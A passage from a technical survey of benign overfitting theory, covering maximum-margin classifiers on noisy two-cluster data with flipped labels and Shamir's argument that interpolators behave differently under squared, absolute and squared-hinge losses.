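Most proofs for the maximum-margin separator use a different model of the data. An input is x = ym + z, where y is the true label, the vectors m and −m are the centres of two clusters, and z is noise with covariance Σ. Each training or test label is wrong with probability ν. Overfitting is benign if the test error tends to ν.

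Chatterji and Long proved one of the first results with flipped labels, in 2021. For normal noise, they require:

- the eigenvalues of Σ are at most 1, and their average is at least a fixed constant;
- p is at least a constant times n² ln n;
- ‖m‖² is at least a constant times ln n and at most a constant times p/n;
- ν is below a small constant.

The error on new labels is then at most ν + exp(−b‖m‖⁴/p) for a constant b. With n = 1,000 and ignoring constants, p is about 7 million and ‖m‖ must be between about 50 and 85. The noise vectors have length about 2,600, but their standard deviation along the line through the two centres is at most 1. The clusters are therefore about a hundred standard deviations apart along this line, and the difficulty is finding it.

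These assumptions exclude the running example, whose average eigenvalue is about 0.0001, and signals with ‖m‖² above p/n. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) show in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* that the assumptions make the inputs so nearly orthogonal that every training point becomes a support vector.

Tsigler and colleagues allow a general covariance with a head and a long flat tail, as in the theory of linear regression. Let s be the tail sum, τ = s/n, and m_i the component of m along eigenvector i. Their bound uses three sums:

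N = Σ m_i²/(λ_i + τ), B² = Σ λ_i m_i²/(λ_i + τ)², V = (1/n) Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + τ)².

For normal noise, the interpolator assigns a new input to the wrong cluster with probability Φ(−q), where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. If ν is below an unspecified constant, q is at least a constant times

N / ((1 + σN)√V + B), where σ = 1/√(ln((3 + 1/ν)/2)).

Without flipped labels, σ is zero.

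The signal may therefore lie entirely in the tail. In regression, the fit loses almost all of such a signal. In the cluster model, however, every input contains m or −m, so the inputs have high variance along m. If Σ has the spectrum of the running example and m has length 1 along a weak direction, the expression is about 51 without flipped labels and 11 with ν = 0.1.

A stronger signal eventually stops helping if some labels are wrong. If m has length 10 instead of 1, the expression rises to about 910 without flipped labels but only to 14 with them. As m grows, the expression with flipped labels approaches 1/(σ√V), which does not depend on m. Apart from constants, V is the error that noise causes in linear regression, so for strong signals, fitting flipped labels does little harm to prediction under the same conditions as fitting noise in regression.

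The result applies to the minimum-norm interpolator, and to the logistic loss only if all points are support vectors. That requires the whole spectrum to have a high effective rank, but in the running example r_0 is 110, far below n. Tsigler and colleagues also assume that the tail matrix has a bounded condition number, which excludes inputs with very uneven tail lengths. They have no matching upper bound on q for flipped labels, though they believe their bound is tight.

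Hashimoto and colleagues study the maximum-margin separator itself and drop two common assumptions, that the noise vectors have similar lengths and that they are sub-Gaussian. Their noise is z = gWξ, where WWᵀ = Σ, the coordinates of ξ are independent with bounded moments of some order above 2, and g is a random size factor like the one in the section on inputs of varying size. Some moment of 1/g of order above 2 must be finite, so g may be small but not too often. When Σ = I, what remains of the error beyond ν depends on

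ν(n/p)E[1/g²] + 1/‖m‖² + p/(n‖m‖⁴E[1/g²]).

Only the last two terms fall as the signal grows. If g² is 1.999 or 0.001 with equal probability, E[1/g²] is about 500, so fitting the flipped labels harmlessly takes about 500 times as many dimensions as when g² is always 1. For fixed ν, normal ξ and p well above n² (or a higher power of n if g is unbounded), they prove that overfitting is benign exactly when ‖m‖ grows faster than (p/n)^(1/4). This agrees with the boundary that Muthukumar and colleagues found. Along a strong direction of variance λ_1, the data split by sign into two halves with centres at ±√(2λ_1/π), so ‖m‖ > (p/n)^(1/4) corresponds, up to constants, to λ_1 > √(p/n).

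Under the weaker assumptions that g is bounded and ξ has finite fourth moments, the sufficient condition requires a higher dimension, with p at least of order n³, or about a billion for n = 1,000.

Hashimoto and colleagues still need near-orthogonal noise vectors, except when the labels are clean and the signal is very strong. Let M be the length of the longest noise vector in the training set. The vector m/(‖m‖² − M‖m‖) gives every example a score of at least 1, so the maximum-margin separator θ̂ has norm at most 1/(‖m‖ − M). Because every score of θ̂ is at least 1, mᵀθ̂ is at least 1 − M‖θ̂‖. Dividing by ‖θ̂‖ gives

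mᵀθ̂/‖θ̂‖ ≥ ‖m‖ − 2M.

If ‖m‖ > 2M, the separator classifies both centres correctly and misclassifies at most a fraction λ_1/(2(‖m‖ − 2M)²) of new inputs. This argument does not depend on the angles between the noise vectors, but it covers only clusters that are completely separated. It fails with flipped labels because a flipped example lies deep inside the wrong cluster.

Classifiers usually have an intercept, a constant added to xᵀθ, which these proofs omit. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extends the results of Hashimoto and colleagues to this case. An intercept is equivalent to an extra feature that equals 1 for every input, which adds 1 to every inner product between inputs and makes them less orthogonal. When g is bounded and 1/g has a finite fourth moment, the proof needs a total variance of at least order n², or n²/ν with flipped labels.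 If all directions have equal variance, the earlier conditions already imply this. Kondo notes that the extra requirement may be an artefact of the proof.

### One solution for several losses

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) explains why benign overfitting cannot be a general property of minimum-norm solutions. Gradient descent from zero can reach the same interpolator with different regression losses, but the best predictor for new data depends on the loss. It is the mean of the labels for the squared loss and their median for the absolute loss, so an interpolator that is close to optimal for one generally cannot be close to optimal for the other.

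Suppose that the only strong feature always equals 1, and that the label is 1 plus exponential noise shifted to have mean 0, where the exponential distribution has mean 1 before the shift. With a suitable flat tail, the interpolator's prediction tends to the mean label, 1, which is optimal for the squared loss. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median label, 0.69, where it is 0.693, compared with 0.736 at the mean. Overfitting is therefore benign for the squared loss but not for the absolute loss.

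For the same reason, the regression theorems assume that the average label is exactly linear in the input. In an example by Shamir, the strong feature x_1 is uniform between −a and a, the label is exp(x_1), and the variance of the tail is proportional to exp(x_1). For a = 1, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of 1.10 on x_1. The interpolator weights each example by the inverse of its squared tail length, as in the section on inputs of varying size, so its coefficient on x_1 tends to zero. The spectrum satisfies every condition for benign overfitting, yet the excess risk stays near 0.41.

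Classification is more forgiving, but the maximum-margin separator also minimises a particular loss. Split each input into head coordinates h_i and a tail, and suppose that the tails are orthogonal with squared length s. If the head already gives example i a score of 1 or more, the tail parameters need to add nothing. Otherwise they must add the missing 1 − y_i h_iᵀθ_head, which costs its square divided by s in the squared norm. The head parameters therefore minimise

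s‖θ_head‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i h_iᵀθ_head)².

The sum is the squared hinge loss. The squared loss has the same value for scores up to 1 but also penalises larger scores. In the running example, with the sign of u as the label, the head parameter is about 0.73 for the interpolator and about 1.05 for the maximum-margin separator. Only about 660 of the 1,000 training points are support vectors.

Shamir proves that the head parameters approach the minimiser of the expected squared hinge loss as n grows. The result holds for almost any fixed distribution of the head, covers flipped labels, and doesn't require every point to be a support vector. It assumes that the tail is normally distributed with equal variances and that p grows faster than n³ ln p, which for n = 1,000 means far more than 20 billion features. Under these conditions, overfitting is benign if this minimiser also classifies as well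 as possible.

Two theorems give conditions under which overfitting is benign. For almost any bounded head distribution that some θ separates with a positive margin, overfitting is benign if the share of flipped labels is below some threshold. If the two classes are also symmetric around a common axis, this holds for any share below one half.

Shamir also proves that for some distributions the minimiser does no better than a trivial classifier. This can happen when most inputs lie close to the boundary and a few lie far from it. Suppose that the head of each input is y times (1, 0) for 10 per cent of inputs, (0, 1) for another 10 per cent, and (0.01, −0.02) for the remaining 80 per cent. The parameters (3, 1) classify all of them correctly. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the training labels are flipped. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected squared hinge loss is then smallest at a score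 of 0.6, because higher scores increase the loss on the flipped examples by more than they reduce it on the others. The loss on each small group is therefore smallest when the corresponding parameter is 0.6, while the large group's inputs are so small that its loss hardly depends on the parameters. The minimiser is about (0.65, 0.50), which gives the large group a score of −0.004. So the maximum-margin separator tends to a classifier that gets 80 per cent of new inputs wrong, although a perfect linear classifier exists.
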